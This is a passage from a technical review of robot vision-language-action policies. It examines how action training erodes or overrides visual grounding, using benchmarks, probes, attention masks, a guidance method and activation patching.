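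SmolVLA's resistance to some false cues did not predict its resistance to others. It ignored the viewpoint in LIBERO and the background in RoboTwin, but on the real robot it followed the combination of cup colour and towel in 27.5% of attempts. In the picking study, it failed completely when familiar objects were placed in regions that were new for those objects. The studies differ in their data and training, and some of SmolVLA's trouble with random placement came from motor control. The test with new pairings of objects and regions is the better comparison, because SmolVLA had practised reaching every region.

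The two results may even have the same source, since a policy strongly influenced by the instruction could pass Gerigk and colleagues' tests and still fail in the picking study. A policy does better on Gerigk and colleagues' tests when the instruction determines its actions. In RoboTwin, the cube starts in the centre and each mat stays on its own side, so the word alone determines where to go. In the picking study, a strong link from the word to familiar places sends the arm to the wrong place.

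Like counterfactual action guidance, task scrubbing could then make an instruction shortcut worse, because it makes the policy rely less on the image and more on the words. Gerigk and colleagues did not test scrubbing on data in which each object always appears in its own place.

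## Measurements of what action training erases

Experiments with planted cues can show why a policy goes to the wrong place, but not whether its backbone could still have identified the right one. Comparing a VLA with the VLM it came from helps answer the second question. If the VLM can tell a yield sign from a stop sign and the VLA can't, training on movements has either removed that ability or left the policy unable to use it. The comparison is difficult because a VLM answers in words and most VLAs can only move an arm.

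### Answering with a placement

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-Think, a simulated test in which the robot answers by placing an object. A carrot sits where the arm can reliably grasp it, next to several flat boards with pictures on them. The instruction names one picture, as in "Put the object on the star", and the robot succeeds if the carrot ends up on that board. The VLM sees the first image of the same scene and has to say whether the named board is there and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right.

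The table compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built from.

| Pictures on the boards | Prismatic, in words | OpenVLA, by placement |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public-information signs | 62% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |

If there are three boards, as the three possible answers suggest, an arm choosing at random would score about 33%. OpenVLA does no better than that on signs, arrows, weather icons and laundry symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that VLAs lose knowledge of things that robot recordings don't contain, but keep knowledge of colour because it is useful for control. This fits the training loss, which doesn't penalise a policy for forgetting yield signs if none appear in the demonstrations.

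*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 1,720 questions in twelve categories. In its test, Act2Answer, the robot puts a cube on one of two pictures, following instructions such as "Put the cube on the more smiling person". Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped the second time. Most categories have 300 attempts, so a score must exceed 50% by 5.7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/300)) to count as better than chance. The study covers seven VLAs and nine VLMs, and the table shows a selection.

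| Model | Colour | Shape | Emotion | Clock time | Traffic signs | Celebrities | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, in words | 96% | 85% | 82% | 96% | 76% | 99% | 52% |
| OpenVLA | 89% | 64% | 48% | 49% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| PaliGemma, in words | 47% | 48% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| π0 | 86% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 48% | 38% | 50% |
| Magma | 89% | 81% | 72% | 77% | 80% | 94% | 51% |

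OpenVLA again retains colour and part of shape but falls to chance on nearly everything else. Magma retains more than the other VLAs, and the study links better retention to co-training, which Magma used. That link is only a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, and InternVLA-M1, which also had mixed training, stays close to chance in most categories.

### When the form of the question decides the score

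The PaliGemma row in the table is a reason for caution about these gaps. PaliGemma appears unable to recognise colours, yet π0, which was built from it, puts the cube on the right colour 86% of the time. It is much more likely that PaliGemma couldn't handle a multiple-choice question than that robot training taught π0 about colours. Guo and colleagues, who got one correct answer out of 20 from PaliGemma, may have run into the same problem. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked PaliGemma to describe emojis in its own words, and its descriptions were good enough to identify the right emoji out of three 89% of the time.

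Other VLMs are also sensitive to wording. Qwen3-8B scored 86% on emotions when the question began "Do you see", but 55% when it was phrased as an instruction to put the cube somewhere. The VLAs always receive instructions, so some of the gap between a VLM and a VLA can come from phrasing rather than training.

After action training, a model's text answers are an even less reliable test of what it recognises. Dalal, Patel and colleagues, in *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, fine-tuned a small VLM on robot demonstrations and tested it during training on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell from 36.4% to 13.5% after 2,500 training steps and to 2.3% after 10,000, even though they changed the backbone only through LoRA. They interpret this as a loss of visual reasoning. But many GQA questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that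 always answered "yes" would score far above 2.3%. This suggests that the model had largely stopped producing usable answers, which could hide what it still recognised. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, give the same warning about questioning VLAs in text.

Answering by placement avoids that problem, but the scores then also reflect the arm's movement biases. On traffic signs, InternVLA-M1 succeeded 87% of the time when the correct picture was on the left and 20% when it was on the right. The average of about 53% doesn't show that the model can't recognise the signs, because an arm strongly biased toward one side would score near 50% whatever its backbone could recognise. Making the pictures 40% larger cut π0's colour score from 86% to 67%, although the colours were the same. After further fine-tuning on a small pick-and-place dataset, OpenVLA scored 37% on clock times. Guessing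 between the two pictures would give 50%, so some of that loss must come from something other than missing knowledge, such as placing the cube outside both pictures.

### Emojis that the robot has never seen

Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed GrinningFace, a test that separates choosing a target from handling the object. They chose emojis because these are common in the web data used to train VLMs, while robot recordings contain hardly any. They kept only emojis that PaliGemma labelled correctly, so the model could recognise them before action training.

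A simulated arm has to put a cube on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. The policies learn from 500 demonstrations with one set of 100 emojis and then face 100 new ones. The positions of the cube and cards vary at random, so neither the scene nor the word indicates where to go. The scoring splits success into two factors:

overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of attempts that end with the cube on any card, and recognition is the share of those attempts that end with it on the right card. If 94 out of 100 attempts end with the cube on a card, and 42 of those end with it on the right one, execution is 94% and recognition is 42/94, or 45%.

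The baseline was a policy in the style of π0, built on PaliGemma and trained on 913,000 robot recordings before the emoji task. With new emojis, it scored 94% on execution but only 45% on recognition, where guessing would score 33%. Its recognition score was 72% on emojis from the demonstrations.

Recognition of the new emojis rose above 90% when the researchers skipped the earlier training on robot recordings and fine-tuned PaliGemma directly on the emoji task with LoRA. However, the model learned more slowly, taking about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple placement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the baseline. So an action expert without earlier robot training can learn to use what the backbone recognises, even for objects that the demonstrations never show, at least when the data contain no easier cue.

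The earlier robot training changed both the backbone and the action expert, so either could be responsible for the baseline's poor recognition. Results from another policy point to the backbone. That policy went through robot training with LoRA, which left PaliGemma's original weights fixed, and it also recognised over 90% of new emojis after LoRA fine-tuning. Its action expert had been trained on robot recordings too, so that training alone can't explain the baseline's failure. However, the expert may have learned differently because its backbone changed less.

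On a real arm, which only had to touch the right card, the baseline chose correctly in 11 of 30 attempts, about what guessing would give. The policy without earlier robot training chose correctly in 20 of the 28 attempts in which it touched a card. Co-training the model to name the emojis on cards in the same kind of tabletop scene did best, with 26 of 30. Co-training on ordinary emoji images, without the tabletop scene, had not helped in simulation. Because co-training on the tabletop scenes practises the ability that the test measures, this result is weak evidence about whether it preserves knowledge in general. Training the policy to predict latent actions (learned codes that summarise a movement) as well as the movement itself gave 24 of 30. Dividing the movements into bins gave 10 of 30, no better than the baseline.

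### Measurements inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal values instead of its answers. Attention maps, which show how strongly a word attends to each patch of the image, are the easiest to look at. For the question "Do you see plate?", Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues show that attention in Qwen2.5-VL concentrates on the plate, while in OpenVLA it spreads to the background and other objects. They conclude that OpenVLA has lost grounding. But OpenVLA wasn't fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL, so the difference may have existed before any robot training.

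The attention maps from GrinningFace suggest the opposite trend. PaliGemma attended only loosely to the named emoji. Robot training shifted its attention towards the gripper, cube and cards, and fine-tuning sharpened it further for familiar emojis. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also noticed that a policy usually succeeded when the description attended mainly to the correct card. Attention is therefore a useful hint, but a map shows only where information could come from, not what that information was or whether the movement depended on it.

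Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a two-dimensional plot while trying to keep similar lists close together. They showed the models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked about each object by name and plotted the models' internal values at that name. The three classes formed separate groups in Prismatic and overlapped in OpenVLA. The 2025 preprint of *Don't Blind Your VLA* calls these plots "illustrative only", because t-SNE distorts distances. A network could also form separate groups from the three different words alone, without linking any of them to the photograph.

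A linear probe gives a numerical measure of what a network's features contain. It is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values while the network itself stays fixed. On 100 categories of photographs, a probe of OpenVLA's visual features was right 79.88% of the time before task fine-tuning and 77.48% afterwards. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues call this a sharp reduction, though the drop is only 2.4 points. Both versions had already been through large-scale robot training, so the comparison doesn't measure what was lost between Prismatic and OpenVLA. The probe also averages over all image patches before classifying them, which discards most of the information about position. A backbone could therefore score well by distinguishing butter from milk, even if it didn't encode where the butter is.

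The probes in the Act2Answer study are more relevant to grounding because they try to read which side the correct picture is on. Averaged over the tested categories, the best layer of π0's backbone gave 65.0% and the best layer of its action expert 55.4%. Retention compares the two after subtracting the 50% expected by chance:

retention = (55.4 − 50) / (65.0 − 50) ≈ 0.36

The figure was 0.77 for OpenVLA and 0.87 for Magma. π0's own placements in these categories were at chance, so its backbone seems to contain some information about the correct side that the arm doesn't use, as we would expect if grounding were overridden. Taking the best of many layers exaggerates the signal somewhat, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A probe can also detect information that no later part of the network uses. Since these probes cover only the VLAs, they don't show how much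 of this information the original VLMs contained.

Dalal and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with the original directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the values of the two networks at the same layer for the same inputs, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both networks, even if the whole arrangement has been rotated or rescaled. For the text tokens, it fell to 0.34 in the last layer after ordinary fine-tuning.

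CKA can be low even when nothing was erased. Suppose the original features vary independently in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Fine-tuning leaves all ten unchanged and adds an eleventh, for the arm's movement, with a variance of 9. CKA is then 10 / (√10 × √91), or about 0.33. Shi and colleagues caution against reading CKA as a score for grounding or language understanding. In their measurements, robot training changed mainly the text features of π0.5 and the visual features of OpenVLA, so "erosion" may take different forms in different VLAs.

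### Holding the features in place

Both research groups also tried to prevent the changes they had measured. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the VLA's visual features towards those of a frozen teacher, the vision model C-RADIOv3:

L = L_action − (λ/k) Σⱼ cos(P(hⱼ), zⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the VLA's vector for image patch j in a middle layer, zⱼ is the teacher's vector for the same patch, and k is the number of patches. P converts the VLA's vectors to the teacher's format, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weight λ is 0.2.

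P has to stay fixed during training, because a trainable P can match the teacher by itself while the VLA's own features hardly change. Average success on the tests with new objects and instructions was 61% with a fixed P and 54% with a trainable one, which is about the same as with no teacher. Aligning a middle layer worked better than aligning an early or late one.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on 1,400 demonstrations and ran 13 out-of-distribution tests. Average success rose from about 54% to 60%. The table shows the tests most closely related to visual grounding and includes a version of the model with a frozen image encoder.

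| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the teacher | Image encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 49% | 61% | 3% |
| Reworded instruction | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Several objects present | 28% | 35% | 1% |
| New positions | 43% | 58% | 3% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 23% | 20% | 4% |

Kachaev and colleagues attribute the frozen version's collapse to a growing mismatch between the fixed visual features and the action parts, which change during training. Whatever the reason, a policy that fails 95% of the time when only the wording is new has probably not learned the basic task, so its scores can't show whether frozen features preserve grounding. They also don't show that freezing fails in general, since SmolVLA normally keeps its image encoder frozen and works.

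Anchor-and-Align, a method from Dalal and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the original VLM as a reference, giving it the same images and instructions as the policy. The anchoring loss is the squared difference between the two networks' values at the image and text tokens, averaged over all 24 layers. After 10,000 steps, GQA accuracy was 35.3% with this loss and 2.3% without it. With the loss, CKA stayed above 0.95 in every layer.

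The second part of the method connects words with movement. For each training example, a program averages the demonstrated movement over the chunk, finds the axis with the largest displacement and picks the matching word: up, down, left, right, front or back. It leaves out examples where the arm barely moves. The backbone is then trained to predict that word at the last text token before the actions. This needs no human labelling because the words come from the recorded movements.

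The table gives success rates on LIBERO-PRO.

| Policy | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 95.4% | 96.2% | 12.6% |
| Anchoring and direction words | 96.6% | 96.2% | 24.4% |

The large gain on reworded instructions is probably real. Chen and colleagues found that the released LIBERO-PRO code never gave the policy the new wording, but here the ordinary policy scored about 21 points lower than on standard LIBERO, so it seems to have received the new wording. On LIBERO-Plus, the full method raised overall success from 85.1% to 90.3%. A test on a real arm adds little evidence. The robot had to pick broccoli from among five toy vegetables, and the three trained versions succeeded four, five and six times in 20 attempts each. The robot was also always asked for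 the broccoli, so it could have ignored the instruction.

### Whether lost knowledge leads to worse grounding

Forgetting traffic signs is different from learning a shortcut. A robot that can't recognise a yield sign lacks knowledge the task requires, whereas the robot in the butter example may recognise butter and still reach for spot A. The knowledge that disappears most clearly in these studies is also of little use in a kitchen. Both OpenVLA and π0 retained their knowledge of colour, which is often enough to pick out a household object.

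Missing knowledge could still encourage a shortcut. A policy that can't match the pictures to the instruction has to put the cube somewhere, and a habit such as always choosing the left side doesn't hurt its performance. But the same habit could also override knowledge that the backbone still has, and a placement score doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing or overridden.

GrinningFace has the best evidence that damage to the backbone makes a robot choose the wrong target. With the same task and demonstrations, recognition doubled when PaliGemma's weights had changed less. But the demonstrations placed the cards at random, so a policy had to recognize them to do well in training. The result therefore shows that protecting the backbone matters when the data already require grounding, but not whether it would help with fifty recordings in which the butter always starts in the same place.

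Several results suggest that knowledge and control don't always improve together. With the vision teacher, OpenVLA became better at handling new objects and positions, but its score on traffic signs stayed at 28% and on arrows at 24%. Its scores rose on colours (from 69% to 82%), shapes (from 40% to 48%) and public-information signs (from 24% to 30%). *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned nine different VLMs into robot policies with the same procedure. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues cite it as showing that a VLM that is better at answering questions doesn't necessarily make a better policy.

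Magma kept more knowledge than any other VLA in Act2Answer. But when Dalal and colleagues asked it which way the gripper should move, its answer matched the movement it produced for the same image only 17.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with six equally likely directions. Magma moved in the demonstrated direction only 28% of the time, so it may have been poorly suited to these scenes.

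The swapped positions in LIBERO-PRO are the closest of these tests to the butter problem, and preserving knowledge was clearly not enough to solve them. The policy with a frozen backbone kept everything its VLM had learned but never succeeded. Anchoring raised success from 6.0% to 12.6%, which is some evidence that preserved features help if the backbone can also adapt to control. Adding the direction words nearly doubled success again. They train the backbone to relate the image to where the arm should go, rather than restoring lost knowledge. Dalal and colleagues also trained a policy with the direction words but no anchoring. It did somewhat worse on reworded instructions (90.4% instead of 96.6%), but they don't report its results with swapped positions, so we can't tell how much the preserved knowledge contributes there.

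## Interventions that tell lost grounding from overridden grounding

The butter's location may be readable from a layer of the backbone even if nothing later in the network uses it, so finding it there does not explain why the arm goes to the wrong place. To test whether the policy uses the location, researchers block or replace some of the network's internal signals while keeping the picture and instruction the same, then watch where the arm goes.

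### A request the network registers but does not follow

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026) kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which learn to predict future video frames as well as movements. In LIBERO's Object scenes, the four policies headed for the scene's original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot arm, π0.5 headed for the requested object in 10.8% of attempts and GR00T in 4.2%.

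The words did have some effect, since replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Linear probes trained on the averaged values of the instruction tokens also identified the requested object almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the requested object, but that this information doesn't control the action.

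The probe result shows that the request reaches the network, but it doesn't show that the network can find the requested object, which is the ability missing in lost grounding. The instruction tokens include the object's name, so a probe could tell "butter" from "milk" even in a network that received no image.

Their other measurements have a similar limit. They estimated from attention that instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action tokens on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. But π0.5's image tokens can also take in the instruction, and the estimate counts everything they pass on as coming from the image. Fine-tuning also reorganised the instruction tokens. When Jiang and colleagues split these tokens' values into 12 components, all 12 came to vary more with the scene and less with the requested object, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. That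 would make sense if the scene had come to determine the movement, but they say they have not established a causal mechanism.

### Where six policies first close the gripper

Zhang and colleagues, in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, first identified which shortcut each policy follows. They applied the two changes from the butter example to five Object tasks, swapping the requested object with another and requesting a different object in an unchanged scene. For the second change, they chose scenes in which the requested object's current position, its position in its own demonstrations, and the position of the scene's usual target all differ. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the policy was heading even if it fumbled the grasp.

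| Policy | Attempts per test | Swapped: closes at old place | Swapped: closes on requested object | New request: closes at scene's usual target | New request: closes at requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
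| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

The first three policies follow the scene shortcut, while the π models follow the instruction shortcut. SmolVLA ignored the planted viewpoint in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, but this resistance did not extend to ordinary LIBERO scenes. Only π0.5 closed on an object that had moved.

These results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, whose π0.5 mostly went to the scene's original target. Li found that usual places overlap in the Object scenes, which probably explains part of the difference, because the overlap can make an arm following the instruction shortcut appear to follow the scene. Zhang and colleagues picked their scenes to avoid this. The two studies may also have used different fine-tuned weights.

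### Tracing the name through training

All three π models are built on PaliGemma, so its behaviour shows what they started with. Zhang and colleagues measured name attention, which is how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to the image patches showing that object, divided by their average attention over all patches. A value of 1 means the name attends to the object no more than to the average patch.

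When a wine bottle was moved, PaliGemma's attention from the bottle's name followed it. In the LIBERO version of π0.5, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the bottle. Averaged over nine moved objects, name attention was 6.4 for π0.5, 0.8 for π0 and 1.2 for π0-FAST. When the instruction named another object instead, π0.5's attention to the same patches fell to 1.3, so its attention depended on which object was named.

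Before LIBERO fine-tuning, when the models had been through only large-scale robot training, the π0.5 base model attended to moved objects about as strongly as PaliGemma did. In the π0 and π0-FAST base models, attention to those objects was already below the image average. All three models later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. LIBERO's fixed layouts therefore can't have removed the pattern from π0, which lost it earlier, during training on far more varied recordings.

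π0-FAST is informative here because it writes its movements as tokens and has no action expert. Driess and colleagues presumed that gradients from an untrained expert had damaged π0, but such gradients can't explain the same loss in π0-FAST.

Attention is only weak evidence of what a network uses, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the image tokens, which the action tokens read. They changed only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much each image token's keys (which other tokens use to find it) and values (which they read from it) changed. In π0.5, the keys of tokens on the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those on the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much. The word "butter" therefore marks the butter in π0.5's representation of the image, while in π0 it mostly affects other parts of the image.

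### Blocking one pathway at a time

π0.5 can apparently locate the butter and still send the arm to the old place. To find out whether the location has any influence on the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked the grounding pathway and the direct pathway separately.

In an attention layer, token i gives token j a score sᵢⱼ, and the scores become weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

A mask sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to add up to 1. If a token's attention weights on three others are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the last one raises the first two to 0.625 and 0.375.

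The grounding mask prevents the image tokens from attending to the instruction, so they still represent the picture but can no longer encode which object the instruction names. The direct mask prevents the action tokens from attending to the instruction, so the instruction can influence the movement only through image tokens that have attended to it. Both masks apply in every layer, every attention head and every step of generating the movement. The researchers checked that each mask blocked its route completely. For example, with the direct mask on, replacing the instruction's internal values left the predicted movement exactly the same.

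The table shows results for 200 attempts per row with the requested object swapped.

| Policy | Mask | Closes on moved object | Closes at old place | Completes task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5 | grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5 | direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5 | both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0 | none | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0 | grounding | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0 | direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |
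| π0 | both | 2 | 128 | 19 |

The first column is stricter than the earlier count. In two of the five tasks, the swap puts the requested object where other tasks' targets usually stand, so the arm could reach it by repeating a motion learned for those tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't count those reaches but keep the attempts in the total, so the highest possible score is 120. With the direct mask, π0.5 reached the moved object in more than half of the 120 attempts that could count.

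The grounding mask eliminated all 29 of these reaches, but it should have made no difference if π0.5's backbone had lost the object's location or if the action expert ignored it. The direct mask more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the old place, so something on the direct pathway had been sending the arm back there. With both masks on, only 4 reaches remained, so the improvement from the direct mask depended on the grounding pathway. This is overridden grounding in the sense of the first section, because the location already influences the arm but another effect of the same instruction usually outweighs it. In a repeat with 250 attempts, the grounding mask again eliminated the reaches, from 35 to 0, and the direct mask raised them to 71.

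Hiding only the object's name from the image tokens still removed every reach, but hiding it from the action tokens barely changed the number of reaches (30 instead of 29). The shortcut doesn't depend on the name's own tokens, perhaps because attention has already passed information about the name to the other words' tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two pathways different instructions. In one task, the image tokens received the request for orange juice while the action tokens received a request for a second object. The gripper first closed at the second object's old location in 16 of 50 attempts, but never did so when the action tokens received the orange juice request or no instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, it closed there first in all 50 attempts. These results are direct evidence that the action-token pathway can carry a remembered location. In the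 other task, with alphabet soup, the second object's instruction stopped the arm from going to the soup's old location but did not send it to the second object's old location.

### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

With the objects in their original places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts under the direct mask. In the larger run, it did so in 213 of 250 attempts under the grounding mask. Either pathway alone is usually enough when both lead to the same place, so ordinary LIBERO scores can't show that the two can lead to different places.

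In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues had already blocked similar connections in familiar scenes. Their results for π0.5 show the same asymmetry.

| Blocked connection | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Between images and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| From text to actions | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| From images to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

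The Goal column is the most useful because the task can't be inferred from the scene alone. π0.5 still picked the right task when the action tokens could not attend to the text, so the image tokens must have carried information about which task to do. They can carry this information without the model locating an object, since each Goal instruction corresponds to a nearly fixed location.

Losing the words of the instruction probably did not cause the fall to 39.0% on Long, though the fall seems to show that longer tasks need the direct pathway. Shi and colleagues report that hiding only the instruction's tokens lowers the average over the four parts by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for hiding the full text block. The 54.5-point fall on Long alone is too large to fit the 1.3-point average. Hiding the full block apparently also hides the marker that opens the text and the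 newline that ends it, so most of the fall must come from losing these. A network can depend on a token that carries no information about the task, which is a reason to be careful with masks.

In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the action tokens' access to the text reduced success to zero on all four parts. OpenVLA places the image before the instruction, and each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the image tokens never receive information from the instruction. Any link between the word and the object therefore has to form in the text or action tokens, and the two-pathway test can't diagnose OpenVLA as it does π0.5.

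### What the masks show about π0

π0 fits lost grounding on each of these measures. Its name attention doesn't follow the object, changing the name doesn't mark the object's image tokens, and unblocking the way for grounding by masking the direct pathway left 198 of 200 first closes at the old place.

These results are consistent with lost grounding but don't prove it. The attention figures are averages over 144 heads, 8 in each of 18 layers. If one head gave the butter 20 times the average attention and the others gave it 0.8 times, the mean would still be only about 0.9. π0's backbone could also hold the location in a form that its action expert never learned to use, and then too the masks would have no effect on reaches.

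In the table's π0 rows, the direct mask changed nothing, while the grounding mask reduced returns to the old place from 197 to 126. The instruction shortcut in π0 therefore seems to run through the image tokens, the route that carries grounding in π0.5. The name "grounding pathway" describes what this route does only in π0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that instruction information in the image tokens may also draw the hand to an old place. With the grounding mask, π0 completed 22 tasks, but only because its arm now often went to the other usual place, where the requested object sometimes stood.

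### From the masks to a correction

If one pathway helps and the other hurts, a policy could strengthen the first and weaken the second while it runs. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, does this without any training. At each of the ten steps that turn noise into a movement, π0.5 predicts a direction v. PSG makes two more predictions from the same state, one with the object names hidden from the main camera's image tokens and one with the whole instruction hidden from the action tokens. The differences estimate what each pathway contributes:

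v_g = v − v(names hidden from image tokens)

v_d = v − v(instruction hidden from action tokens)

The policy then moves along

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Setting b = 1 subtracts the whole direct effect, leaving the prediction under the direct mask plus the grounding effect multiplied by a, which the researchers set to 5. The prediction for opening and closing the gripper does not change.

Suppose positive numbers mean movement towards the butter's new place, and π0.5 predicts −2, towards the old place. It would predict −3 with the names hidden from the image (v_d) and +1 with the direct pathway blocked (v_g). PSG then gives −2 + 5 + 3 = +6, towards the new place. If the prediction without any instruction is 0, counterfactual action guidance (CAG) at its usual scale of 1.5 gives −3, which sends the arm more strongly towards the old place.

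The table compares the three on π0.5. "Reach" means that the gripper first closed on the requested object or, in tasks without grasping, that the robot's first contact was with that object.

| Test | Measure | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, positions swapped | Reach | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Object, positions swapped | Success | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Goal, positions swapped | Reach | 75.8% | 66.8% | 87.0% |
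| Goal, positions swapped | Success | 33.2% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, task changed | Success | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-CF | Success | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Original LIBERO | Success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

The large gain on swapped Object scenes also supports the diagnosis. PSG never receives the object's position, so the information that redirects the arm must come from the policy. π0.5 also already had enough skill to complete many of these tasks at the new positions. In a smaller test, amplifying the grounding effect alone raised reaches from 42 to 89 of 200, removing the direct effect alone raised them to 75, and doing both raised them to 105.

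CAG sometimes reinforces the instruction shortcut. It lowered reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 of 50, and the gripper mostly closed first on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. But it raised reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47, so the simple account of one dominant direct effect doesn't hold for every object.

Zhang and colleagues chose the two weights using tasks and starting states that partly overlap with the evaluation, so the attempts that shared neither give a fairer comparison. On those attempts, π0.5 reached the requested object 18.2% of the time without PSG and 42.5% with it, and its success rate roughly doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. On the full test, a second set of random noise gave nearly the same result as the first.

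PSG also increases the time needed to generate each chunk of movement from 0.16 to about 0.25 seconds, which is similar to CAG. It lowers success by 1.5 points on the original tasks and from 85.8% to 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus's layout test. Reaching the right object doesn't guarantee success. With PSG, the arm reached the moved orange juice every time but got it into the basket in only 14% of attempts.

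The average on swapped Object scenes hides large differences between objects. PSG raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but four of the ten objects, including the barbecue sauce, stayed at or near zero. In all ten images examined, another product's name drew more attention to the sauce bottle than its own name did, and the grounding effect gave no reliable direction to amplify. The sauce's location was reachable, since RSS, a method that requires further training, reached the sauce there in 98% of attempts. So π0.5 may have overridden grounding for butter and weak or missing grounding for barbecue sauce.

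To show that attention can stay on the old target, Jiang and colleagues use an example in which the request changes from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. Given this exception, π0.5's failure to follow the name there may be specific to the sauce.

Distance also limits PSG. In Goal scenes with the target moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing the policy's own grounding effect with a push in the true direction raised the rate to 81%, so the internal signal is useful but often too weak or inaccurate. On π0, PSG produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 attempts, as expected if the policy has lost its grounding and there is little to amplify.

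### Copying values from one run into another

Unlike masking, which removes information, activation patching replaces it by running a network on two inputs and copying some internal values from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, the copied values carried information that affects behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* notes that this takes a full extra pass through the network for every layer and position tested.

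Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, ran over 775,000 such interventions on π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. For example, the instruction might ask for an apple on the left while a banana is on the right. The researchers copied values from three kinds of donor run. The robot's reach then shows whether the copied values encode the name of the requested object, the layout of the scene or the location of the target.

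| Donor run | Values carry the name | Values carry the layout | Values carry the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana requested, objects swapped | goes right | goes right | stays left |
| Banana requested, same scene | goes right | stays left | goes right |
| Apple requested, objects swapped | stays left | goes right | goes right |

They measured the effect as the fraction of the way that the patch moved the predicted path towards the path for the other object:

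E = ⟨τ_patch − τ₀, τ_ref − τ₀⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖²

Here τ₀ is the original path, τ_patch is the path after patching, and τ_ref is the path in the original scene when the instruction is for the other object. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of τ_ref and 1 if it moves the path all the way to τ_ref.

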